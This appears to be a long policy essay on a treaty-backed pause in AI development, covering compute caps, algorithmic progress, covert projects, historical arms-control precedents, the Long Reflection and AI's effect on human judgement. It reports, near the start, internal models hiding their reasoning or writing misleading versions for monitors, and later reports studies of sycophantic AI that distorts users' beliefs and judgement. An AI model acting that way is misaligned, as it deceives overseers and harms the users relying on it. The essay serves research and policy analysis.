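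Unreleased models can also do harm themselves, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The company said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

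A limit on release could even concentrate power further. According to Mills, some people want the strongest models to stay inside the leading companies, which would offer outsiders products for science, business and other work. Patients and customers would get some of the benefits, much as they would under Wei Dai's controlled access. But in Dai's version, governments would also have agreed to limit AI. Without that agreement, a few companies would have far more capable systems than anyone else, including the officials responsible for regulating them.

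Employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety. Even executives who wanted to stop would have to consider that a competitor might not. To end the race, governments would have to limit what companies train and how they use their models internally, and inspectors would need access to unreleased systems.

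## How long the interim period could last

Even if the United States and China signed and kept an agreement to limit AI, and most other countries joined, the limit would weaken over time. Researchers would find ways to train AI with less compute, chips would get cheaper, a government might start a covert project, and the two leading powers might fall out. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026), who helped write the draft treaty, sorts such threats by how easily governments could repair the damage. He thinks they could win back a country that had refused inspections and might, with difficulty, recover chips that had spread too widely. But he thinks reversing progress in algorithms would be almost impossible, because nobody can make researchers everywhere forget a more efficient way to train AI.

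### Better algorithms and cheaper chips

A cap on training compute works only while a dangerous model needs more compute than the cap allows. Suppose the cap is 100 times below the dangerous level, and the compute needed to reach that level falls by a factor of *r* each year. The margin then lasts

log 100 ÷ log *r*

years. That is about 4.2 years if *r* is 3, the rate Scher and colleagues used, and about 11.4 years if *r* is 1.5.

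More recent estimates of *r* differ widely. In October, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four earlier figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and got about 2.5, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. His main input was the falling cost of running a model of given ability, which is only a rough guide to the cost of training one. For training, Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI gave a best guess of 10 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and put an 80% chance on the true figure being between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the institute behind the draft treaty, has the highest estimate. One of the lowest, 1.6, comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a study of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

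Cheaper chips let more people afford the operations a dangerous model needs, but they don't reduce the number of operations, so they don't bring the model under the cap. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses 1.3-fold. Someone buying chips in secret would benefit from both cheaper chips and better algorithms. The table's last column is for a buyer who can at first afford a hundredth of the compute needed, if compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year.

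| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a dangerous model fits under the cap | Time until the secret buyer can afford one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 9.8 years | 5.3 years |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 5.0 years | 3.5 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.2 years | 3.1 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2.0 years | 1.7 years |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.0 years |

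Cheaper hardware and more efficient training have together made GPT-2 XL much cheaper to reproduce. By Gundlach's figures, OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 to $50,000 to train it in 2019, and Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, reproduced it in 2024 for $672. Cheaper hardware accounts for about a tenfold saving. Karpathy also needed about a third as many operations, because his data was better and he repeated it less, and he probably ran his chips more efficiently.

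The formula also shows that governments gain more by slowing research than by lowering the cap. At Tadepalli's rate of 2.5-fold algorithmic progress a year, a margin of 1,000 instead of 100 would add only two and a half years. Slowing progress to 1.5-fold a year would add more than six.

None of these rates is well established. Epoch AI found that the error bars on published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, mainly because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use and benchmarks go out of date quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also gives a median of about 10-fold, but describes its method as quite unreliable.

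The 60-fold figure is probably too high for this purpose. It measures how quickly developers match what another model can already do, often by training on that model's output. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's abilities with 3% of the compute. If an agreement came early enough, developers would have no dangerous model to copy.

A cap might also slow algorithmic progress by itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that save more compute as training runs get larger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If governments stopped training runs from growing, these savings would stop growing too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) allows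 that researchers with fixed compute might instead learn to get more out of small runs, which would be the hardest to police under an agreement.

Automated research could instead speed up progress. Tadepalli simulated AI that improves itself with no extra chips or human researchers, and in 49% of his runs progress kept accelerating. He warns against reading that figure as a probability. His model also leaves out any bottleneck in training compute, which a cap would create. Still, governments can't assume that rates from the 2010s will hold once AI does much of the research.

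A rate between 1.6 and 3 seems a reasonable guess for a world with a cap but no limits on research, so a 100-fold margin would last between four and ten years. The size of that margin is itself an assumption, since nobody knows where the dangerous level is.

Governments could lower the cap as algorithms improved, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. The draft treaty allows up to sixteen H100s outside monitored sites. If algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient each year, a single H100 could do the work of those sixteen within about three years. Barnett thinks controls on compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

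### What a covert project could do with the missing chips

In Plan A, inspectors find 98.5% of existing chips. As a worst case, Astral Codex Ten assumes that a cheating government uses the other 1.5% to train the most dangerous military AI it can. Plan A calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason Plan A aims to finish within a decade or two.

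A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement was baffled by this estimate and asked why a covert project would need "10+ years to do 1 year of work", especially when companies have to publish their methods. In the scenario, the deal takes full effect in 2030, and superintelligence would arrive in 2031 without a deal.

One author replied that the covert project would have far too little compute, equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. The world would have about 200 million at the start of 2029, with around half of them used for AI research. The 500,000 figure is consistent with the 1.5% if China owns about a sixth of the world's chips and hides 1.5% of its own.

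A rough calculation suggests that this reply is right only if algorithms improve slowly. Suppose the remaining work would take 100 million chips one year with current algorithms. A project with 500,000 chips would need 200 years if its algorithms never improved. If better algorithms made each chip 1.5 times as productive as the year before, the project would need about 11 years, which is close to the paper's estimate. If productivity grew 2.5-fold each year, it would need less than six.

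The true figure could be higher or lower. Some training runs need a huge number of chips at once, which would hold a small project back. But researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so a project with 200 times fewer chips may be less than 200 times slower. Another commenter thought that most chips break after about five years of use. If so, a project that couldn't replace them would have fewer and fewer working chips just as its algorithms were getting good.

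The author accepted that the number of new algorithms reaching a covert project matters, which is one of the main reasons Plan A is meant to get most of its progress from added compute. The author also expected lie detectors and better monitoring to make governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project existed. Nobody has built lie detectors good enough for this, so governments shouldn't rely on them when estimating how long an agreement is likely to hold.

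Large secret programmes have lasted a long time before. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, then spent nearly two decades developing them in secret, with tens of thousands of staff. That convention had no inspectors, so an AI agreement with inspections should do better, but the Soviet case is a reason not to assume that spies would quickly find a hidden project.

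A covert project might not need to train a model. Barnett points out that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The best downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training routinely produces many copies, and no government can prove to a rival that it has deleted them all. If any of the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI could automate AI research, an agreement signed now would start with very little margin.

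### Whether to ban research or publish it

Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of progress at the usual rate. They also worry that somebody will find an alternative to deep learning, the approach behind nearly all current AI, that needs far less compute.

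To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues believe this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Barnett adds that other countries might notice if top researchers disappeared into a secret programme. He thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He acknowledges that rules for human researchers would achieve much less once AI could do the research itself.

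Plan A does nearly the opposite and makes companies publish their research. A METR employee argued for this on the blog Planned Obsolescence, drawing on a recent assessment of risks at several AI companies. The assessors had to justify each question in advance, and the companies decided what the public could see. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. If research were open, outsiders could look for dangers nobody had thought to ask about, and a company's competitors could point out when it broke the rules. The writer conceded that publishing the research would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China.

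Critics fear that open research would help the wrong people. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects the crucial advance to come from people who experiment with small models and publish what they find. He thinks tens of thousands of groups and individuals could then train a superintelligence from scratch. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement cited Byrnes and proposed treating advanced AI methods like military radar technology, which the US government has restricted since the Second World War. Under this proposal, only researchers with a security clearance could learn the methods, and American and Chinese officials would always be present in each other's laboratories.

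Another participant warned that if those laboratories discovered a very efficient method, both governments would know it, and each could secretly run its own superintelligence. The deal would then last only if both were too afraid of misalignment to try. One author objected that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. An author also argued that it is probably impossible to solve alignment without also improving algorithms, so a strict ban might delay the research the agreement is meant to allow.

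The two camps also disagree about how likely small groups are to find such a method. One commenter estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale compute, which would leave small groups little to discover. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* supports a similar conclusion, but Epoch AI notes that the paper extrapolated from experiments about 100,000 times smaller than the training runs it drew conclusions about. A study of past innovations also can't rule out a new kind of AI that works well on modest hardware.

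Another disadvantage of publication is that it is irreversible. A commenter worried that new techniques might make existing downloadable models much more dangerous, even though those models looked safe at release.

The better policy depends largely on how long governments want to wait. Plan A needs its limits to hold for about a decade, and it uses that time to study increasingly capable AI, so open research may be worth the risk. For a halt of several decades, some restriction on research seems unavoidable. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 2.5-fold a year, it would fall by a factor of about 100 million in twenty years, and no practical cap on compute could be set low enough to allow for that.

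### Dismantling chip production

Governments could make a long halt more secure by destroying advanced chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild its capacity for advanced AI, which would give others time to step in.

China's recent experience suggests that this is realistic. Advanced chip factories print the finest parts with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML. According to a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, China has been trying to build its own since about 2019. A team that included former ASML engineers reportedly finished a prototype in 2025, and the government wants it to produce working chips by 2028. Even a rich state with experienced engineers may need nearly a decade to build such a machine, and would need longer if the suppliers of parts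 had also closed.

One Plan A author pointed out that a covert project would matter more in a world with so few chips. For example, by 2040 negotiations over restarting AI might be stalled, while a project with 100,000 hidden chips had improved its algorithms 10-fold or 100-fold and was a few years from automating AI research. The commenter who had proposed dismantling the industry thought espionage was more than 70% likely to expose such a project, and that other countries would then bomb it. He also doubted that a clever AI could do much without factories and robots to control.

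A bigger drawback of halting chip production during the interim period is that useful AI needs chips too. If chips last about five years and nobody makes new ones, hospitals and schools would gradually lose the AI they depend on. Scher and colleagues would let existing chips stay in use, partly to preserve safe uses of current models. A milder policy would let factories replace worn-out chips but not expand supply or develop better designs. People could then keep the benefits, but a country that broke the agreement could start training much sooner.

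### How earlier agreements ended

An agreement can also break down while its technical rules still work. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint as they grow richer, and he warns that a war between the United States and China could make cooperation impossible. Letting people use existing AI should make the agreement more popular, but they may come to want better versions. A twenty-year agreement would normally have to survive at least three American presidents.

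The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 shows how fragile an informal pause can be. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a treaty, but with no signed agreement or inspections. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, and the United States followed two weeks later. By the end of October the Soviet Union had set off the largest nuclear explosion in history, so it must have used the pause to prepare.

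The comparison with AI is imperfect because other countries can detect a large nuclear explosion from far away, while a training run can go unnoticed. The three governments also already had nuclear weapons, so stopping tests didn't deny them the technology. More encouragingly, they signed a treaty in 1963 that banned all tests except those underground. An AI agreement might also revive after a collapse, but only if nobody had built an AI that nobody could control in the meantime.

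Biologists had more success with a voluntary pause. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975, at a conference at Asilomar in California, they agreed to replace the pause with safety rules that became stricter as experiments became riskier.

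Supporters of the interim story hope an AI pause would end the same way, with researchers resuming once they know how to work safely. But the biologists needed to wait only about seven months. They were a small community, most of them relied on public grants, and few companies had money at stake. They could also begin with harmless organisms and learn from small mistakes, whereas humanity might not recover from its first serious mistake with superintelligence.

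The Iran nuclear deal had thorough inspections and still failed. In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. President Trump, who thought the deal too weak, withdrew the United States in May 2018, little more than two years after the deal took effect. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, compared with the deal's limit of 3.67%.

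Unlike the Iran nuclear deal, an AI agreement would restrain both leading powers. The United States could leave the Iran deal without Iran responding with a nuclear build-up on America's scale, at least for some years. Leaving an AI agreement would immediately free China to race as well, so each government would have a stronger reason to stay. But the Iran deal shows that a change of president can end an agreement even when inspectors are satisfied.

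New START is the most hopeful of the arms-control cases. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010 to limit their long-range nuclear weapons, building on the first START treaty of 1991. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 amid the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Astral Codex Ten cites both treaties to warn that even arms control that holds for a few decades can fall apart, so governments shouldn't take too long over AI. Barnett concludes from the same treaties that rivals can accept intrusive inspections even when they deeply distrust each other.

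Missiles, though, are large and easy to count. A few hidden warheads would also matter little between countries that each have more than a thousand, while a single hidden AI project might be decisive. The treaties limited a mature technology, so a number agreed in one year meant much the same ten years later. An AI agreement would need constant revision, and each revision would give a dissatisfied government another chance to withdraw.

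Both the test moratorium and New START broke down during crises over other matters. An AI agreement could break down the same way in a crisis over Taiwan, even if neither side had cheated. These cases are too few to estimate a probability, but they suggest that ten years is achievable for a well-inspected agreement and that several decades is optimistic.

### What could follow a collapse

If an agreement collapsed after ten years, developers would resume with better algorithms and chips than they had when it began. If algorithms had improved 2.5-fold and chips 1.5-fold each year, each dollar spent on training would buy about 550,000 times as much effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute, which combines better chips, higher spending and better algorithms, normally grows about tenfold a year. Companies could therefore make nearly six years of ordinary progress as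 soon as they could build the clusters and train new models.

That is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because a cap might also have slowed algorithmic progress. If algorithms had improved only 1.5-fold a year, the jump would be about 3,300-fold, or three and a half years of ordinary progress. Companies would also need time to get ideas that worked in small experiments to work in large models.

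A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that Plan A's open research would let dozens of laboratories reach the same level during the deal. If the deal then failed, dozens of companies would be racing instead of a few. Another participant thought even a complete shutdown could do more harm than good if research into cheaper chips continued, because AI would advance so much faster afterwards.

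Plan A responds that people would have done far more alignment research by then, with much better AI to help them. A sudden race would be less dangerous than one today if that research had succeeded. If it had failed, governments would face a faster race among more competitors, with alignment still unsolved. They could reduce that danger by limiting the supply of chips during the agreement and by negotiating in advance what each side would do if the agreement ended. For example, they could keep inspectors in place for a year while they tried to negotiate a replacement.

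## Whether the time would be used to solve the hard problems

Even if an agreement held for ten years, nothing in it would make people use the time to work on the hard problems. Alignment researchers can at least describe their goal. The questions of what humanity values and what it should do with the long-term future are much older, and the philosophers who have thought most about setting aside time for them want far more than a decade.

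### The Long Reflection

Toby Ord describes such a period in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival. He divides the future into three stages. People first reach "existential security", where the risk of a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential is low and stays low. They then work out what kind of future they want, in a stage he calls the Long Reflection. They act on the answer only in the third stage, perhaps by settling other star systems.

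Security in Ord's sense is demanding. If the risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last only about 100 more centuries on average. If people started at 1% and cut the risk by a tenth every century, their chance of never suffering such a catastrophe would be

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90%.

Carlsmith estimates the risk from causes other than AI at about 10% over a century, ten times Ord's starting point. Humanity would therefore still be far from secure when an interim period began.

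*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects William MacAskill's early descriptions of the long reflection from interviews. MacAskill wants such a period mainly because thoughtful people have often been confident and badly wrong. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery, and MacAskill thinks people today probably make mistakes as grave. He hoped that people with different values could find a goal they all supported, or at least a compromise. He imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another interview suggested a million years, which is still short compared with how long civilisation might last.

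MacAskill rejected the shortcut of telling obedient AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. He called that "quite a reckless thing to do", because it would close off other options. He would rather have AI supply arguments and people judge them, with people perhaps handing more of the judging to AI very gradually.

Ord said in 2026 that he had always pictured the Long Reflection taking place before superintelligence, and he thought MacAskill had too. It therefore closely resembles the interim story, as Rohin Shah suspected, but the two differ greatly in length. Ord would ideally like the Long Reflection to last thousands of years. Judging by past treaties, a well-inspected agreement could last about ten.

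Ten years could change which questions people take seriously. In a 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Ord said that in the 1950s hardly anyone thought of the environment as a moral issue. *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book on pesticides, appeared in 1962, and he believed that within ten years all but one English-speaking country had a cabinet-level post for the environment. He also said that people don't yet need to know the fundamental nature of goodness, as long as they avoid the futures that are clearly among the worst. An interim period could plausibly be enough to avoid those futures.

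### Whether it would take a world government

The economist Robin Hanson criticized the Long Reflection in 2021. He pointed out that irreversible change is ordinary, because many small choices, each easy to undo, can add up within a few decades to something extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take far more control over people's lives than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson thought a body with that much control would deserve the name "world government". He also expected people to get used to a static world and see it as ideal. If ending the Long Reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

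In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a 2026 post by Wei Dai, Ord replied that Hanson was arguing against a straw man, because neither Ord nor MacAskill had proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. They would put off only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. People could take such a step once they were sure that the risk was low, had found a safer version, or had learned that they couldn't avoid the risk. In the meantime, they would build "narrower and safer tools", such as Wikipedia, programs that prove theorems, and the mathematics software Mathematica.

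This answers the charge of stagnation better than the charge about authority. Ord's book also lists genetic improvement of human biology among the steps that call for reflection first, and a government that wanted to delay such improvement would have to monitor clinics as well as data centres. Even a ban on superintelligence alone requires foreign inspectors and a search for hidden chips. Hanson's worry about vetoes applies to the draft treaty too, since either the United States or China could presumably block a decision to lift the limit.

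In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2021), Felix Stocker objected to the order of the stages. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a global government or a single dominant power, and creating either is the kind of irreversible choice that people are supposed to postpone. He also doubted that 500 generations would make sacrifices for people further from them in time than the builders of the pyramids were. Anyone who expected to gain by moving first would be tempted to break the arrangement, and others who foresaw this would have less reason to keep it.

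The interim story avoids some of these difficulties. Most people who accepted a ten-year or twenty-year limit would live to see it end, and they would need only an agreement about AI rather than an end to every danger.

### Dai's case that time is not enough

Dai, who gave the interim story its name, doubts that a shortage of time is the main problem. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he objects that calls for an AI pause leave its length and purpose open, and that the Long Reflection implies people just need more time to think. He thinks people are currently too flawed to build powerful AI, oversee it, or serve as the model for its values.

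The first flaw on Dai's list is that every leading moral theory has serious problems, so people have no workable ethical framework to give an AI. People are also bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and don't realise it. He cites FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and the early years of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as cases of people who tried to do enormous good while taking their own competence for granted. He argues that much moral behaviour is a competition for status, and that careful thought earns little status in most places. Flattery, hero worship and plausible-sounding philosophy also easily lead people astray.

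Dai thinks people put too much faith in partial solutions because they underestimate these problems. One of his examples is Tool AI, the kind of system Aguirre would permit. Limited AI might stop people from building something they can't control, but it wouldn't make them wiser. In 2019 Dai rated the interim story's reliance on human safety as only "medium", though his list of flaws seems to support a rating of "high".

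He is hopeful because humans have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on these flaws over a very long time. He therefore wants to preserve the conditions that allowed this progress and give nobody the power to end it for good.

Ord agreed with so much of this that he didn't see the two proposals as rivals and would endorse both. He regards Dai's list as a guide to what people would have to fix during the Long Reflection. He wasn't fully persuaded, though, and said he was unsure what it would clearly mean to say that humans are bad at philosophy. He is also more hopeful than Dai, because people made great moral progress over the last three thousand years, when very few had the freedom to think about such things. He expects them to succeed if they avoid the traps and have enough time.

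Ord and Dai disagree about what has to come first. Ord would deal with current dangers and build good defences against new ones before people turn to reflection. Dai believes that humanity can't be secure until it has mostly corrected itself, because even with every other danger gone, people might adopt a set of beliefs they could never escape, or stop reflecting too early, wrongly thinking they had finished. Ord replied that such traps would probably develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them, though he conceded that removing every trap first and reflecting afterwards is a simplification.

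Ord's order is more practical for AI policy because governments can already count chips and inspect laboratories, while nobody knows how to measure a civilisation's wisdom. One reader asked how anyone would know that humans had become safe, and suspected that the true answer was "never", which would make the proposal unworkable. Another reader suggested looking for a mathematical model of how well politics and culture keep up with technology.

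Another reader suggested that, because societies learn by trial and error, it may be enough to keep their mistakes small and slow enough to correct. This more modest standard would be much easier to apply, because officials can ask whether people could undo any particular step. But it doesn't settle when to build superintelligence, since people may not be able to undo that step.

### Whether there is moral progress, and where it leads

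Dai and Ord both rely on the belief that people have become morally better. One commenter on Dai's post thought the improvement was "99% fake", arguing that mass media made it more rewarding to look good in public and machines made it easier to behave well. For example, a rich person in 2026 has much less use for slaves than a nobleman did in 1526. Most people also say they oppose cruelty to animals but keep paying for it, which the commenter took as evidence that their underlying morals haven't changed.

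If that is right, limited AI might improve people's behaviour without anyone solving a moral problem. For example, cheap substitutes that tasted as good as meat could spare more animals than a decade of moral argument. But such progress would depend on circumstances and might disappear if cruelty became useful again, and it would be a poor reason to trust people with superintelligence.

Another commenter questioned whether reflection leads to a single right answer. A person's conclusions may depend on the order in which they read the books. People also have moral experience only of lives like their own, so their judgements about very different futures are unreliable. A student may sincerely value becoming a doctor, train for ten years and find out in her first month of work that she hates it. The commenter advised against pursuing any set of values too hard, and suggested beginning with changes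 that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty. This is close to the interim story, and one attraction is that nobody has to find the final answer.

A third commenter thought that people have no complete set of values to discover. Instead, they extend their existing values when something new happens, and the commenter thought there may be several legitimate ways to do so. Stocker raised a similar doubt, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to argue that the classical and Christian ideals are both recognisably good, but that nobody in two thousand years has managed to live fully by both. When a reader asked whether reflection could settle what makes something valuable, Dai thought it very plausible but far from certain that it could, and wanted people to find out before doing anything irreversible.

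If moral questions have no single answer, a society that waited for everyone to agree would wait forever. It would do better to negotiate a fair division among people who still disagree. MacAskill suggested a division of this kind, in which different parts of the universe could follow different ideals. Negotiating it might take years, but probably not millennia, so it suits an interim period better than the search for moral truth does.

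### What AI advice does to judgement

All of these proposals assume that people would think at least as well during the wait as they do now. But people would spend those years asking AI for advice, and existing AI often flatters its users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but on average the models told them they were not 51% of the time.

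The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering AI or one that was not. Those who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the AI's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

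The experiment measured what people intended to do after one conversation, and the effect may fade. Encouragingly, the researchers set up a model that didn't flatter, which suggests that companies could too. But companies have an incentive to make models that flatter, because customers like flattery and companies use customers' ratings to train their models.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for more serious cases, in which an exchange could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values. In some, Claude agreed with users who believed they were being persecuted. In others, it wrote whole romantic correspondences and specified how many hours to wait before replying, and users appeared to send the messages word for word. A few later regretted it, saying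 things like "it wasn't me".

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But if a service handled 100 million conversations a day, a rate just below that would still mean nearly 100,000 cases. Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The reason is unclear, and the kind of user who sends ratings may have changed. Users gave moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average.

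That last result counts against a more hopeful argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to improve people's reasoning overall, partly because they assume that users will prefer honest models and that competition will reward the companies that make them. The evidence on personal advice suggests otherwise, but the evidence on questions of fact is more encouraging. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 lowered people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. They also worry that people may become too hard to persuade, because someone who knows that AI can argue well for anything may ignore it when it is right.

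Limiting AI's capability wouldn't solve these problems, because the models that cause them are already in use. Restricting AI to giving advice wouldn't solve them either. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains power as its user stops second-guessing it, and that its own answers affect how quickly this happens. Testers will miss this gradual change if they only check before release that no single answer could do much harm. The paper concludes that "the dangerous capability is not intelligence; it is persistence." An interim period of twenty years would give even a weak AI a long time to win people's trust.

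Using the same few models for a long time might also make people's opinions more alike. One commenter on Dai's post attributed moral progress to many people with different blind spots correcting each other. If most people consult similar AI assistants, they may come to share the assistants' blind spots. Under a strict treaty, companies could do only limited further training on old models, so people in 2046 might get moral advice based on the assumptions of 2026.

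Much depends on how companies design the assistants. In an interview with Wiblin, MacAskill suggested training AI to help users reflect on their own values without steering them towards a particular moral view. A government could require similar training, but it would then have to decide which answers count as steering, and a government with strong opinions might abuse that power.

### Growing richer while losing influence

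Even people with excellent judgement need the power to act on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose that power without any AI rebelling. Companies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because they depend on those people. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments need citizens for taxes, soldiers and everyday cooperation. This dependence gives people influence even where they can't vote.

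If AI did most of the work, firms and states would depend less on people. Competition would push firms to take people out of decisions, as Gwern expected, and a state funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. These losses of influence would reinforce each other, since companies that grew rich from AI could lobby for rules that allowed more of it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish an extreme outcome, in which people can't afford necessities, from a milder one, in which they grow richer but lose influence over their societies. They compare the milder outcome to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Indigenous artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, but their communities have little influence over the states they live in. Rising incomes during an interim period could similarly hide a loss of control.

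Delegating decisions is not in itself a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate while keeping the ability to change the goals and the rules. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. During an interim period, a ministry or hospital could test for this by overruling its AI from time to time and seeing whether the staff can still do the work.

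The seriousness of the danger depends on where governments set the limit. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A firm limit would stop that progress. If AI stayed at its late-2026 level, employers would still need people for many jobs. Under Plan A's much higher limit, most people stop working. The version of the interim story that offers people the most wealth would therefore also put at greatest risk the influence they would need when deciding about superintelligence.

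### Leaving problems to superintelligence

Perhaps people don't need to solve all of the hard problems themselves. If researchers can make superintelligence safe, it could help with the rest, and work done beforehand might turn out to be wasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems but not for all. They would start early on a problem in any of three cases:

- It arises before superintelligence is available to help.
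- The best chance to deal with it will have passed by then.
- Early work would bring the help forward, improve it, or give more people access to it.

One of their examples is the division of power. Before anyone has built superintelligence, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Afterwards, the winner would have no reason to share. Treaties and institutions also take years to set up, and superintelligence might not shorten that by much. The table applies their test to the problems that humanity puts off in the interim story.

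| Problem | Can it wait for superintelligence? |
|---|---|
| Making very capable AI safe | No, because the help would not be trustworthy until people had solved it |
| What humanity values | Partly, but AI is already influencing what people believe and want |
| How to share power and wealth | No, because agreement is easiest before anyone has won |
| How to use the rest of the universe | Mostly, if governments first agree not to send out probes to settle it |

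On this view, an interim period could be fairly short, because philosophers could leave most of their questions open. Researchers would still have to solve alignment, and governments would still have to settle how to share power.

Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger, told Forethought in September 2026 that handing high-stakes decisions to AI was the most likely route to a great future. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), written under his pen name, Bentham's Bulldog, he estimated a 60% or so chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Even if they couldn't, he expected AI to come closer to those answers than humans would. He judged that current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students.

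Adelstein considers two ways to make AI systems better at philosophy. In the first, philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and developers use the grades to build better ones. Those systems then grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if a judge can recognise philosophy that is better than its own. He thinks people can, since it is easier to see that a great philosopher's work is good than to produce it.

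The second method comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligences that reason in different ways, see which does best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and trust that one on moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog admits that skill at forecasting may not carry over to ethics, where the right answer might depend on starting from the right intuitions.

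Dai and Adelstein disagree most about whether people can recognise good philosophy. Dai believes that clever but mistaken arguments easily fool people. If so, philosophers might give high grades to an AI that was merely persuasive, and each later generation of AI would be more persuasive still. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein, also doubted that such repeated grading would work well enough.

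During an interim period, researchers could test part of Shulman's method by training limited AI to argue for conclusions that philosophers know to be faulty and seeing how often expert judges notice. The full method needs several superintelligences, so no one could use it to decide whether building the first one would be safe.

### Whether comfort would help

Limited AI is supposed to make the wait pleasant, and there is some reason to think that this would also make people more careful. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that as societies become richer, they tend to spend more on safety, fight fewer wars and become more democratic. A rich person has more to lose and gets less from a further rise in income. Economists describe this with an index of risk aversion, which American federal guidelines set at 1.4. On that figure, if somebody's income rises to *y* times its present level, a further doubling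 is worth

*y*^(−0.4)

times as much as it would be worth today.

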